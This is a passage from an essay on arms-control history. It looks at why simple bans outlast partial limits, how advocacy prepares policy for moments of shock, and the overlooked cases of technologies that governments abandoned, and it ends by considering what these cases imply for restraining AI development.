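The list suggests an eighth cause, the simplicity of the rule. Complete bans have mostly done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities collapsed in wartime. The 1980 rules on where armies could lay mines failed, while the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did much better. Governments sometimes hide exceptions in the definitions. The cluster-bomb treaty forbids using the weapons "under any circumstances", but Australia made sure that its definition let Australia keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank charges.

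It is hard to define a simple limit on military AI. Scharre and Lamberth compare banning all military AI to banning industrialisation in the late nineteenth century, because nobody could say where the line should go. They think limits on particular uses are more realistic.

Whether a rule is legally binding seems to matter little. Governments have broken treaties in wartime and kept informal understandings, such as the superpowers' unwritten restraint on anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. Rivals also don't have to be on good terms for arms control to work. An analysis in War on the Rocks that looked beyond American and Russian experience found that it is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

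### The case that argument matters

Argument helps produce several of the seven causes, so it may be a mistake to treat it as their rival. Military utility depends on what armed forces believe, and advisers can change those beliefs, as Meselson tried to do with germ weapons. Stigma begins when people persuade others that a weapon is disgraceful. Verification improves when someone builds the instruments, as American environmentalists and Soviet scientists did in Kazakhstan. Even after a shock, someone has to interpret what happened, as critics of gain-of-function research did with the accidents of 2014.

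Argument also gives leaders a proposal to act on when circumstances change. Opponents of nuclear testing had a bill ready in 1992, and campaigners against blinding lasers had a draft treaty in 1995. In the bird-flu dispute of 2012, nobody had prepared a workable way to restrict the sensitive details, and the journals published everything.

Defenders of programs prepare options too. Edward Teller had been promoting the hydrogen bomb for years before the Soviet test sent Washington looking for a response, and the Army had binary weapons ready when Congress grew more worried about Soviet gas. A ready proposal therefore helps explain which policy a government chooses after a shock, but not whether the shock benefits critics or defenders.

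Some effects of argument may take decades to appear. A working ban on chemical weapons came in 1997, 98 years and two world wars after the gas declaration of 1899. Richard Price's history of the gas taboo makes a good case that the first declaration mattered, but a claim about effects so distant is almost impossible to disprove. Effects this slow would also be little help to critics of a program that could do its damage within a few years.

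### Restraint that few people notice

Successful arguments may be easy to miss because they leave nothing to study. The forgotten cases in Matthijs Maas's Verfassungsblog essay also include Teller's plan for a bomb with the force of ten billion tons of TNT, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, which never went beyond planning. The United States abandoned a scheme to use half a billion copper needles in orbit for radio communications, and Soviet officials rejected an early version of the internet. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for some 250 years.

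Maas adds that such decisions are easy to overlook in hindsight. Once a government has dropped a technology, people tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Some abandoned projects also left no public record, so the true number may be higher. Maas thinks governments have shown more restraint than one would expect if they simply pursued their interests.

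A long list of abandoned projects does not show how common restraint is, because nobody knows how many dangerous ideas governments considered and then pursued. Abandoning some of them also took little sacrifice. For example, a country that already had thousands of hydrogen bombs lost almost nothing by not building one large enough to destroy a continent.

The reasons for individual decisions also need checking. Maas credits treaties with ending weather-control programs of the Vietnam era, but American cloud-seeding over Southeast Asia stopped in 1972, four years before governments agreed on a treaty against it. Earlier press reports and questions from Congress are a likelier cause. That would still count as a success for critics, but for those in the press and Congress rather than those who sought a treaty.

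Maas is also cautious about applying these cases to AI. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next, and several are competing to build the best one.
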